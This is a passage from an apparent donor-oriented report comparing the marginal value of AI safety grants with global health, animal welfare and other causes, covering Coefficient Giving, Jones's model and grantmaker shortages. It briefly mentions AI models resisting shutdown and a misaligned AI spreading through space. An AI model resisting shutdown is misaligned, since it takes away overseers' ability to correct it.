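Part of this advantage comes from grants that Good Ventures won't make. For example, some conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. Policy groups also gain influence from having the right donors, such as right-of-centre donors for a right-of-centre group or European donors for a group working on European policy. Since Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving supply so much of the field's funding, other donors can also fund work that these two overlook.

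Many organisations also want to get only a minority of their money from any one source. If a group won't take more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from someone else lets it accept another from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving describes this as an implicit match.

The value of a donation match depends on what the matching dollar would have done otherwise. Suppose Good Ventures' marginal grant does one unit of good per dollar (all numbers in this example are invented). If the matched group also does one unit per dollar, the donor's dollar does one unit of good and the match adds nothing, because the matching dollar would have done one unit elsewhere. If the group does two units per dollar, the donor's dollar does two and the matching dollar does one more than it would have elsewhere, for a total of three. A match therefore makes a gift more valuable only if the group already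 does more good per dollar than the marginal grant.

Coefficient Giving's last reason is that the whole field is short of money. It estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. The same climate total is only 5 to 8 times the $1.85 billion expected for AI safety philanthropy this year. A shortage across the field should raise the value of Good Ventures' marginal grant too, so it doesn't explain why an outside donor would do better than Good Ventures.

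The claim of 2 to 5 times compares some AI safety grants with others, so it can't show that AI safety does more good than global health or animal welfare. If Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant did a tenth as much good as the same money spent on mosquito nets (another invented figure), a grant five times better would still do only half as much good as the nets. The post is an appeal to donors who might give $250,000 a year or more, and it doesn't show how Coefficient Giving worked out the range.

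Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have updated the multiple since budgets tripled, and it could have risen or fallen. It could have fallen because other donors have arrived and may have filled the best funding gaps. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million across all causes. A Coefficient Giving recruitment post, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes dozens of philanthropists hoping to put tens of billions of dollars into the field within several years. But if Good Ventures now funds weaker grants than it did in 2025, the multiple could have risen without outside donors doing any more good. It would help a donor today to ask for the comparison with current grants.

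### Jones's model of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) works out how much a country should spend on AI risk in total. He starts from the $10 million value of a statistical life that US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000).

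The $100,000 is the total payment for removing the whole risk, however long the risk lasts. If the catastrophe would strike once in the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the payment over that time, at roughly 5% to 10% of income a year. They should pay only for the part of the risk that their money would remove, so Jones assumes that at most half the risk can be removed, however much is spent, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

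The model combines these numbers for a typical American aged 40, who faces a one-time extinction risk of 1% in ten years' time. By then the person has fewer years left to lose, so with some discounting for delay, the remaining life is worth about 120 years of income. Removing half of a 1% risk is worth 0.5% of that, or 60% of one year's income. Jones gives an approximate formula for the best share of GDP to spend each year:

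best share ≈ willingness to pay − 1 ÷ (effectiveness × years)

With the baseline assumptions, the approximation gives 0.6 − 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 0.4, or 40% of GDP. It is inaccurate for shares that large, and the exact solution is 15.8%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
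| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Catastrophe is 5 years away | 16.9% |
| Catastrophe is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The best share of GDP to spend on AI safety can fall as spending becomes more effective, because less money is then needed. It also falls to zero if spending is very ineffective. In the model, the best share is 5.9% of GDP if a fifth of the risk can be removed, but zero if only a tenth can be.

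Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Jones gave no weight to future generations in any of these runs. In January 2026 Jones still reported much the same results to Gilson (2026), of Stanford's business school, and said the right number "is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

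These shares look too high by the model's own numbers. A person in the baseline values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's income, or about $51,000. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about $134,000 and removes only two thirds of that risk. The cause appears to be that the March 2025 draft counts the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

If we count all ten years of cost, the best share of GDP to spend in the baseline case falls to zero. Spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, would remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is worth $25,000 per person. Even the first dollar would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety. But with a 5% risk, the median in the survey of AI researchers, the first dollar buys about $2 worth of safety and the best share is roughly 8% of GDP.

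Jones's method can justify enormous spending only if the risk is well above 1% or safety work is more effective than the baseline assumes. The effectiveness figures are guesses, because no one has spent a year's GDP on AI safety and the model uses no data on what the first few billion dollars achieve.

### A thousandfold shortfall

Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), used Jones's results to estimate how neglected the field is. The post put 1% to 8% of US GDP at $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year and compared this with world spending on AI safety of just over $100 million in 2024. It concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times that amount.

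Eight per cent of US GDP was about $2.3 trillion, not $1.5 trillion, and the $100 million funding figure was too low even for 2024, when Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million. With this year's expected funding of $1.85 billion and a GDP of about $31 trillion, 1% to 8% of GDP is about 170 to 1,300 times present funding. If we count all ten years of cost in Jones's model, the shortfall could range from zero at a 1% risk to more than a thousandfold at a 5% risk.

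Even a real thousandfold shortfall wouldn't show that AI safety is the best cause. A commenter on the post pointed out that charities save lives in poor countries for around $5,000 each, 2,000 times less than the $10 million in Jones's calculation. A rich country can be right to buy safety for its own citizens at a price that is far too high for a donor who is free to help anyone.

Impatient_Longtermist agreed, and replied that Jones's argument is meant for policymakers. It uses the government's own value of life and counts only Americans and only the next 20 years, so officials can accept it without changing how they normally weigh costs and benefits. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general, with no special concern for the distant future.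 Impatient_Longtermist's reply is a good defence of Jones's paper, but it means giving up the claim that the paper ranks causes.

A better reply for a donor is that a government following Jones would keep spending until saving one more American life cost $10 million. Present spending is far below that point, so the next life should cost less than $10 million to save. How much less depends on how quickly returns fall as spending grows.

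If returns are logarithmic, a field with a thousandth of its ideal budget does a thousand times as much good with its next dollar as it would with the full budget. If AI safety is that underfunded, saving an American life would cost $10,000 instead of $10 million. Extinction would kill everyone, and the world has more than 20 times as many people as the United States, so the cost per life worldwide would be under $500. AI safety would then save about ten times as many lives per dollar as the best health charities.

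Jones's own model assumes that returns fall much more slowly, so the first dollar does little more good than later ones. With the 5% risk and all ten years of cost, the first dollar saves lives at about $5 million per American life, or about $200,000 per life worldwide. The health charities then save about forty times as many lives per dollar, even though ideal spending in the model is still more than a thousand times the present level.

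## The case that other causes do more good with the next dollar

Saving a life through AI safety could cost anywhere from under $500 to about $200,000, depending on how fast returns fall. With a range that wide, another cause could well do more good per dollar.

### Global health and measured results

GiveWell's range of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved covers four programmes. Saving a life cost an average of $3,500 through vitamin A supplements, $4,000 through malaria medicine, $4,500 through payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their babies, and $5,500 through mosquito nets. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) rates the evidence as "exceptionally strong" for all except vitamin A, where it rates the evidence "very strong" because studies disagree about the size of the effect.

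GiveWell (2024) uses a grant for malaria medicine in Nigeria to show how it arrives at such a figure. Children under five take the medicine monthly during the peak malaria season.

| What $3,000 does | Result |
|---|---|
| Buys monthly courses of medicine at $1.37 each | 2,189 courses |
| Protects children for the whole season, at 4.4 courses each | 498 children |
| Malaria deaths expected in a year among them and nearby older children | 4.1 |
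| Share of those deaths that fall in the malaria season (70%) | 2.9 |
| Deaths the medicine prevents (46%) | 1.3 |
| Lives saved after other funders move some of their money elsewhere | 1.0 |

Researchers can check most of these steps against surveys and trials, and GiveWell states its doubts. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) notes that an observational study of large programmes found smaller effects than the trials did, and that drug resistance could weaken the medicine. The medicine might also save the same frail children each year, in which case GiveWell would be counting one life several times. A summary of *Are our top charities saving the same lives each year* puts the likely overestimate at about 10%, and at 80% in the worst case. If such problems made the true cost twice the estimate, the Nigerian grant would still save a life for $6,000.

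The next donation probably does less good than these averages suggest. GiveWell estimates that its 2025 grants did, on average, 16 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark. Its minimum for funding a grant was eight times the benchmark, and it has since lowered that to six. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), the change may allow about $90 million of grants this year that it would otherwise have turned down. Extra money pays for grants near the minimum, so saving another life may cost more than the published range.

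The benchmark is also a simplified cash transfer that counts only what the recipients can buy. GiveWell now thinks the main cash programme of the charity GiveDirectly does three to four times as much good as that, so six times the benchmark is only one and a half to two times as good as that programme. But cash also limits how far returns can fall, because hundreds of millions of very poor people could still receive it. There is also plenty left to do in health. GiveWell (2026) reports that more than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, and calculates that seven in eight of those deaths would not happen at rich countries' death rates.

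*Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (Karnofsky, 2011) gives a statistical reason why measured results may deserve more weight than speculative ones. Most programmes achieve modest results, so an estimate of a spectacular result is probably much too high. The rougher the estimate, the more we should adjust it towards the typical result.

In an example with invented numbers, a typical programme does one unit of good per dollar, and about two thirds of programmes do between a tenth of a unit and ten units. We estimate that a malaria grant does 10 units per dollar and an AI safety grant 1,000, but the malaria estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 2 and the AI estimate by a factor of 100. A Bayesian adjustment moves both estimates toward the typical programme's one unit, and moves the less certain estimate further, so the malaria figure falls to about 8 and the AI figure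 to about 4.

Those two figures are medians, so the truth is as likely to lie above them as below. A donor who wants the highest expected value should use averages instead, which are about 10 for malaria and 33 for AI safety. The AI safety average is higher because its estimate is rougher, which makes an enormous result more likely. In this example, the correction shrinks AI safety's lead from 100-fold to about threefold but doesn't reverse it. Donors who would rather be confident of doing some good could still reasonably choose malaria.

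Supporters of AI safety also have a good reply that doesn't require an extreme estimate. Suppose the next life saved through global health costs $10,000 (an illustrative figure). Reducing extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) would save 800,000 present lives in expectation, and saving that many through global health would cost $8 billion. If the $1.85 billion that philanthropists may give AI safety this year reduced the risk by a quarter of a basis point, it would save about as many lives per dollar as global health. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, that is one part in 4,000 of the total. The next dollar will do less than the average dollar, but for such a person it would do more good in global health only if AI safety work is very ineffective at the margin.

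### Animal welfare and the weight of a hen

Animal charities can help many animals per dollar. In 2019 the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that campaigns to make food companies treat chickens better had affected 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar. Comparing that with help for people requires an estimate of how much a chicken's suffering matters.

Rethink Priorities estimates an animal's welfare range, the distance between the best and worst it can feel, as a fraction of a human's. It looked for behaviour and mental abilities that might indicate how intensely an animal feels, then discounted the result for the chance that the animal feels nothing. In 2023 its middle estimate was 0.33 for chickens and 0.03 for shrimp. The plausible range for chickens ran from 0.002 to 0.87.

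The value of helping hens depends heavily on this number. Suppose a dollar moves hens out of cages for a total of ten hen-years and improves their lives by a tenth of their welfare range (both figures are illustrative). At a weight of 0.33, the dollar does as much good as a third of a year at the full human range. If we treat that loosely as healthy life, a year costs about $3. At a weight of 0.002, a year costs $500. Coefficient Giving will now pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life in its health grants, so helping hens costs far less than that limit at the higher weight and five times as much at the lower one.

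The weights also assume that welfare consists of pleasure and pain. Someone who thinks that friendships, plans and knowledge matter in themselves would probably give chickens less weight. The 2019 estimate may be out of date too, since campaigners have already won over many of the companies that were easiest to persuade.

Rethink Priorities has tried to compare all these causes on one scale. Its cross-cause model, software released in 2023, estimates how much a project in global health, animal welfare or existential risk adds to total welfare. Users can replace its assumptions with their own.

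Rethink Priorities' comparisons from that period often favoured animal projects when the animal weights were close to its own. Only the least plausible of the existential risk projects came out ten times as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns, or as a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp farms. The rest were either roughly as cost-effective as the animal projects or about a tenth as cost-effective. Much lower animal weights made the existential risk projects compare better, but many of the plausible ones still weren't ten times as cost-effective as the animal projects.

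Attitudes to risk also matter, and different attitudes can favor different choices. Suppose one grant is certain to save 100 lives and another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. The second saves 1,000 lives in expectation. But a donor who dislikes the risk of achieving nothing might square the probability of success, which would lower the second grant's score to 0.001 lives and leave the first at 100.

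Other donors care more about avoiding the worst outcomes for the world than about whether their own money makes a difference. Extinction is among the worst, so they give extra weight to anything that makes it less likely. Both kinds of donor could call themselves cautious, but these donors would choose AI safety, while those who want their own money to make a difference would choose hen welfare or malaria nets.

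Rethink Priorities calls its own model inadequate for definitive comparisons. The results are best read as evidence that farmed animals are a serious candidate for the next dollar, since a donor needs to give chickens only moderate weight to reach that conclusion. Farmed animal charities may soon have more money, too. In an Associated Press report carried by KSL, the head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animals' welfare, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy as Anthropic's staff begin to give.

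### Biosecurity, nuclear security and whose money counts

80,000 Hours ranks engineered pandemics almost level with losing control of AI, but Coefficient Giving committed five to six times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity in 2024 and 2025. If that ranking is right, the next dollar should do more good in biosecurity, unless progress there is much harder.

The ranking is open to dispute, however. The 2022 forecasting tournament also asked about other causes of extinction.

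| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Experts | Strong forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.07% |

The experts thought AI three times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, and the forecasters thought it 38 times as likely. Biosecurity's smaller budget could easily outweigh a threefold difference in risk, but probably not a 38-fold one. But Covid-19 killed millions of people without threatening the species, so a donor who cares about present lives should also count the benefit of preventing or containing the next pandemic of that kind.

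How much is spent on nuclear security depends on whose money is counted. 80,000 Hours put philanthropic spending on nuclear risk at about $57 million to $190 million in 2021, while governments probably spend billions a year on preventing nuclear war. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the field's largest private funders, has since wound down its nuclear grants.

If philanthropists spend $100 million a year on nuclear security and all funders, including governments, spend $4 billion (illustrative figures), a gift looks 40 times larger relative to existing spending when we leave out governments than when we include them.

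People who prefer to count only philanthropy argue that private and public money pay for different work. A defence ministry is unlikely to fund critics of its own launch procedures, however large its budget. A small grant to those critics might change how the ministry spends billions, so more government money can make philanthropy more valuable.

Opponents reply that any problem looks neglected if we count only a small enough part of the work on it. Governments also have their own reasons to prevent nuclear war, so if an obvious project has no funding, there may be a good reason that outsiders can't see.

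Counting all spending is the safer starting point, because it doesn't assume that philanthropists have found something governments missed. A donor who thinks philanthropists have found such a gap can treat that work as a separate, smaller problem. Whichever method we choose, we should also use it for AI, because counting every government's nuclear budget while leaving out AI companies' safety teams would make AI safety look more neglected than it is.

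### Tarsney and Thorstad on the value of the future

These comparisons mostly count people alive today. If future generations count equally, preventing extinction can look vastly better than everything else, because humanity might last for millions of years. The philosophers Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad have given reasons to distrust the largest estimates of that benefit.

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) starts from the difficulty of predicting the effects of our actions in the distant future. Suppose a grant prevents human extinction. The benefit lasts only until some later event cancels it. A different catastrophe might destroy humanity anyway, or another intelligent species might have evolved in our place if we had died out.

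If there is a constant yearly chance of such an event, a simple version of the calculation is:

expected benefit = chance that the grant prevents extinction × value of each year ÷ yearly chance of a cancelling event

The benefit lasts 1,000 years on average if it has a one in 1,000 chance of being cancelled each year, and a million years if that chance is one in a million. Nobody knows which chance is closer to the truth, and the grant is worth a thousand times more if it's the second.

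The uncertainty matters even more if humanity might settle other star systems. A civilisation spreading in all directions fills a volume that grows with the cube of time. In Tarsney's second model, the value of each year can grow in the same way. The total benefit is then inversely proportional to the fourth power of the chance that something cancels the grant's effect, so a tenfold lower chance makes the grant 10,000 times as valuable.

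Suppose, as an invented example, that we are 99% sure of one figure for the cancelling chance but think there is a 1% possibility that the true figure is ten times lower. That 1% possibility accounts for 99% of the grant's expected value. Tarsney concludes that preventing existential catastrophe does well for someone willing to maximise expected value in every case. On some views of the world, though, most of that value comes from minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, and a donor may reasonably refuse to rest the whole decision on those.

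Thorstad's objection in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) applies to people who think existential risk is high. If humanity faces a large risk in every century, surviving this one doesn't gain it much time. At a 20% risk per century, a civilisation that survives this century can expect to last about five centuries, including this one, so preventing a catastrophe now saves about five centuries rather than millions of years.

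Reducing risk this century by one basis point is worth 0.01% of that expected lifetime. The table shows how this value changes with the risk in later centuries.

| Risk in each later century | Expected lifetime after surviving this century's danger | Value of removing one basis point now |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 centuries | 18 days |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 1 year |
| 0.01% | 10,000 centuries | 100 years |

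In this model, even eliminating all of this century's risk gains only one century if later centuries remain just as dangerous. Reducing risk has astronomical value only if risk falls soon and stays extremely low for a very long time. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good enough reasons to expect this.

People in AI safety often answer that advanced AI could itself cause the fall in risk. An AI that reliably did what people intended might help them prevent pandemics and wars, so surviving its arrival would make later centuries much safer. That could be right, but it is a further claim about what AI will do, and a high estimate of the danger from AI doesn't support it.

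Even the bottom of Thorstad's range is large. Eighteen more days of civilisation for eight billion people is about 400 million years of life. At $100 per year of life, removing a basis point of risk would be worth $40 billion to a donor who counts future people equally. His argument greatly weakens the claim that existential risk must beat every other cause, but work that removed a basis point for a few billion dollars would still be an excellent buy.

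### Surviving or flourishing

William MacAskill accepts that the future matters enormously but doubts that survival is the best thing to work on. He makes this case in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He treats the value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future is if it does.

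Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and a surviving civilisation achieves 10% of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value is then 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. If the chance of survival stayed at 80% but survivors achieved the best feasible future, the expected value would rise to 80%, a gain of 72 points. On these numbers, the problem of a disappointing future is 36 times as large as the problem of extinction.

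The result depends mostly on the 10% figure, which is an assumption. MacAskill defends low figures by arguing that a civilisation could be rich and peaceful and still lose most of the possible value through one moral mistake, such as mistreating animals or conscious machines. Someone who expects a free and wealthy society to correct its mistakes would choose a much higher figure.

A larger problem may also be harder to make progress on. A donor can pay for a test of whether a model resists shutdown, but it is harder to name a grant that would predictably improve people's values a thousand years from now. The best candidates are grants to influence decisions that could soon become permanent, such as who controls the most powerful AI systems and what values developers give them. In this report, AI safety includes preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, so following MacAskill's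 argument would move some money within the field as well as out of it.

Another argument for improving humanity's future rather than preventing extinction is that if humanity died out, aliens might eventually use the stars and planets it would have settled, perhaps to create lives just as good. Very large estimates of the future's value come mostly from settling space. If aliens would recover three quarters of what humanity would have achieved (an illustrative figure), preventing extinction would lose three quarters of its long-run value, but this would not reduce the value of improving humanity's own future.

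This would weaken the long-run case for biosecurity and nuclear security more than the case for alignment. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave space to other civilisations, but a misaligned AI could spread through it and take resources they would have used well. The argument is a weak reason to move a grant today, because it depends on guesses about civilisations nobody has observed and has no bearing on the eight billion people alive now.

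### Splitting money among worldviews

The choice between AI safety, malaria nets and hen welfare depends partly on moral questions that more data won't settle. A donor can choose the answers that seem most likely and give everything to the cause those answers favour, or divide the money among several worldviews, each a reasonable set of answers. Karnofsky argued for dividing it in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), when he helped run the foundation that became Coefficient Giving.

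Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that future generations count fully or not at all. In this invented example, AI safety does 1,000 units of good per dollar if they count and one if they don't, while global health does 10 either way. AI safety's expected value is about 500 units per dollar, so a donor maximising expected value would give it nearly all the money, despite thinking there is an even chance that global health does ten times as much good.

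Diminishing returns alone would change this only slightly. If returns were logarithmic and those scores applied at equal budgets, the best split would still give global health only 2% of the money. One separate argument for a more even split is that the two worldviews measure good so differently that a score of 1,000 in one and 10 in the other may not be comparable. Another is fairness, since people who held the two views might well agree to share the budget if they didn't know which view would have the larger numbers.

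If a donor splits money between causes and AI safety is much better than the rest, every dollar given to something else does less good than it could have. The same is true if global health is better. Giving each worldview a fixed share also leaves open how large the shares should be and which worldviews are reasonable enough to get one.

*Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* (Rethink Priorities, 2026) describes a fund, launched in May, that calculates how to divide donations among other funds working on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. The calculation models different moral weights, attitudes to risk and ways of combining ethical views. The announcement estimates that 98% of the effective altruism community's work on setting priorities in 2025 went into a two-step process rather than into directly comparing opportunities in different causes, as the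 fund does. One commenter objected that half the research team had been strong advocates for animal welfare and none seemed to have a special interest in global health. Such backgrounds may well influence judgements about which worldviews deserve weight, so donors should look at the weights before they rely on the result.

Coefficient Giving splits its funding between causes on a larger scale than any other funder. In 2026 it expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety, and it has also promised $1 billion to programmes that GiveWell recommends. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says the original commitment to those programmes for the year was $175 million.

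Within health, Coefficient Giving tries to equalise returns. In July it doubled the most it will pay for a year of healthy life from $50 to $100, a bar it estimates at about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell requires six times, so a dollar at its bar does about a third more good than one at Coefficient Giving's. The larger commitment to GiveWell should narrow that gap. Coefficient Giving also expects returns to fall more slowly at GiveWell than in its own health portfolio, which makes GiveWell a good place for a large sum. This comparison covers only health and wellbeing grants, so it doesn't show that the last dollar does equal good in malaria and AI safety.

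Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), thinks GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants have modest extra value because they diversify a portfolio of risky research and policy work. His colleague Otis Reid thinks the comparison of funding bars already captures that value.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) calls the increase in health giving a one-off surge. The foundation expects much more money to reach these causes later, and wants to fund good programmes now and help them grow before that money arrives. It admits the money depends on volatile assets and may never come. AI progress is a secondary reason for giving now. Coefficient Giving expects that if people handle advanced AI safely, the world will become much richer and need less health aid, which gives donors who are optimistic about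 AI a reason to pay for malaria nets sooner.

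## The case that people, not money, are the limit

Comparing causes by how much good a dollar does assumes that someone can turn the dollar into useful work. Many people in AI safety think the main problem now is finding people who can do this. The largest funders have more money than they can spend well, so a suitable worker may be worth more to the field than a large donation.

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving called staff time "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact", and said that AI safety and biosecurity had more promising projects than people to work on them. Its giving has grown quickly despite the shortage, but on this view it would grow faster with more people.

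### What one more grantmaker adds

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, wrote in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026) that he expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. With one hire fewer, he wrote, that money would usually go unspent for another year. When a strong candidate turns down an offer, Coefficient Giving often ends up with one grantmaker fewer instead of filling the place with a runner-up, and it routinely finishes hiring rounds below its target.

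The shortage comes largely from grants that create new organisations. Coefficient Giving also funds proposals that people send in and renews grants to past recipients, but creating an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar. Its staff have to work out what the field lacks, search for a founder and help that person start. Coefficient Giving has shifted towards creating organisations because many gaps never attracted a good application, and it closed a call for proposals to free up the staff.

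The $30 million overstates what a new grantmaker adds, because money left unspent this year can still be granted later. If a year's delay cuts the good it does by 20% (an invented figure), granting $30 million one year earlier is worth about as much as an extra $6 million, which is still a lot for one person to add in a year. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two or three years would estimate a much larger loss from delay. The loss would also be larger if the team were still short-staffed next year, because the unspent money would then take even longer to grant.

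The first-year forecast also looks optimistic. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grant teams, so $1 billion of grants in 2026 is about $23 million per person. A newcomer who moved $30 million would exceed that average, although some of the 43 probably manage others instead of handling grants.

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) writes that during two and a half years at Coefficient Giving he regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough to fund get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. He estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He also thinks more grantmakers would bring in more money, since donors give more readily when someone can find and check the opportunities. Like Muehlhauser, he was writing to persuade people to become grantmakers.

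Marcus Abramovitch, who runs a small AI safety fund on Manifund, doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. He calculated that with about 1,400 workers and 50 grantmakers, each grantmaker would have 28 workers to look after, or about three organisations of ten people. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that it would be better to count everyone who could work in the field if they had funding. Abramovitch's arithmetic suggests that looking after existing organisations can't keep 50 people busy full-time, so the case for hiring more grantmakers depends mainly on the new projects they would find or create.

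### Scott Alexander's five organisations

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, couldn't see why any money should go unspent. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, he offered a quick proof of concept by naming five organisations that he thought could each absorb an extra $10 million and do more good than harm with it, even by Coefficient Giving's own standards. Three of them (Palisade, Apollo and METR) study dangerous behaviour or abilities in AI systems. The others were the training programme MATS and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI.

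Alexander also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people temporarily, who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it is too difficult to do well, the fund should stop.

Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss particular groups, but he gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient Giving rates highly might still have a funding gap:

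- It wants several funders, and money from outside Coefficient Giving is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough per dollar to meet Coefficient Giving's funding bar.
- It has found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient Giving can't recheck every recipient every few months.
- It is waiting for a review that nobody has had time to do.

He added that Alexander might sometimes have missed a large grant that Coefficient Giving had just approved. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

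Only the last two reasons describe a shortage of grantmakers. The first describes a shortage of independent money, which other donors could relieve. The second isn't a shortage, because Alexander asked only whether the extra money would do more good than harm, and a grant must do much better than that to meet a funding bar. So an organisation can need money while its main funder has plenty. But Muehlhauser attached no amounts to the four reasons, so we can't tell from the exchange how much idle money one more grantmaker would release. One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant, which would help answer that question.

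This year's results give Alexander's other point some support. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, twelve part-time recommenders allocated $63 million, or about $5 million each. Lightcone Commons, which uses a similar process, expects to grant $45 million in its first round with fifteen part-time evaluators. But the head of the company that runs the Fund's process admitted that it had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications its evaluators recommended had not gone forward. Muehlhauser answers that the Fund mostly responds to applications, whereas most of his team's new staff time would go into strategy and creating organisations.

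Coefficient Giving has also sped up its grantmaking without hiring. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Slow procedures must therefore have caused some of the delay. Faster procedures reduce the need for new grantmakers to clear the queue, but they also let each grantmaker give out more money.

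### Founders and experienced managers

Aaron Scher, another commenter, asked what extra grantmakers would do in a field with plenty of money and few strong applicants. More people to assess applications wouldn't help much, so the new staff would have to bring about good projects that nobody had proposed. Scher had seen no evidence that this works well enough to justify hiring them.

The published evidence is thin. Hazell's main example is MATS, which students connected to a Stanford group started as a side project. Coefficient Giving gave it $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows, and cohorts now have about 100. The grant looks excellent, but the students had already thought of the programme and started work on it, so it doesn't show that a funder can invent a project and then recruit someone to lead it. Hazell says many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive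 to publish.

Muehlhauser describes founders as another bottleneck, one that grantmakers can ease by spending longer looking for them. In September, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to start AI safety organisations. Funding ranges from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to expand. Coefficient Giving is probably not short of money if it has to advertise for founders while offering sums this large.

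In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS offers one explanation for the shortage. He argues that researchers get more status and often better pay than founders, so people who might have built something do research or leave. Applications to mentor at MATS were growing by about 50% a year, but the number of employed researchers by only 25%. Kidd attributes the gap to a lack of founders and training programmes, though he runs such a programme himself.

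A critic replied that anyone who only wants to add to the number of researchers could join a large employer such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can hire many of them. The critic also worried about inexperienced founders, because a misguided charity can carry on as long as its donors stay, whereas a bad business loses its customers. The critic expected many young founders to end up selling training materials to AI companies, with little benefit to safety. That is a good reason to be selective about founders, so money alone won't quickly produce many more of them.

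Experienced managers are scarce too. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, and concluded that the field had too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones. Organisations therefore hire very selectively and turn away promising people. Muehlhauser has hired grantmakers straight from university, but can take on only as many as his managers can support. Hazell adds that a manager can check a researcher's work before it is shared, while a bad grant is harder to catch in time.

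One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving hire more managers. Higher pay might attract some from other industries, and Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to budget for higher salaries. But a manager hired away from another AI safety organisation leaves a gap there, and a recent graduate needs years to gain the same experience.

### What training programmes achieve

AI safety research has no comparable shortage of people who want to enter the field. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's summer 2026 applications, gives the latest figures.

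| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 9% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 6% |

The 63 people who were ranked but not offered a place went on a waiting list. Mentors had judged them worth ranking, so MATS could probably have taken more people with more mentors and places.

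MATS alumni also seem to do well after the programme. Eighty per cent work in the field, and MATS says that around 10% of its 446 past fellows have co-founded AI safety start-ups. But a selective programme would probably have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing. In an earlier MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen may well have entered the field without MATS.

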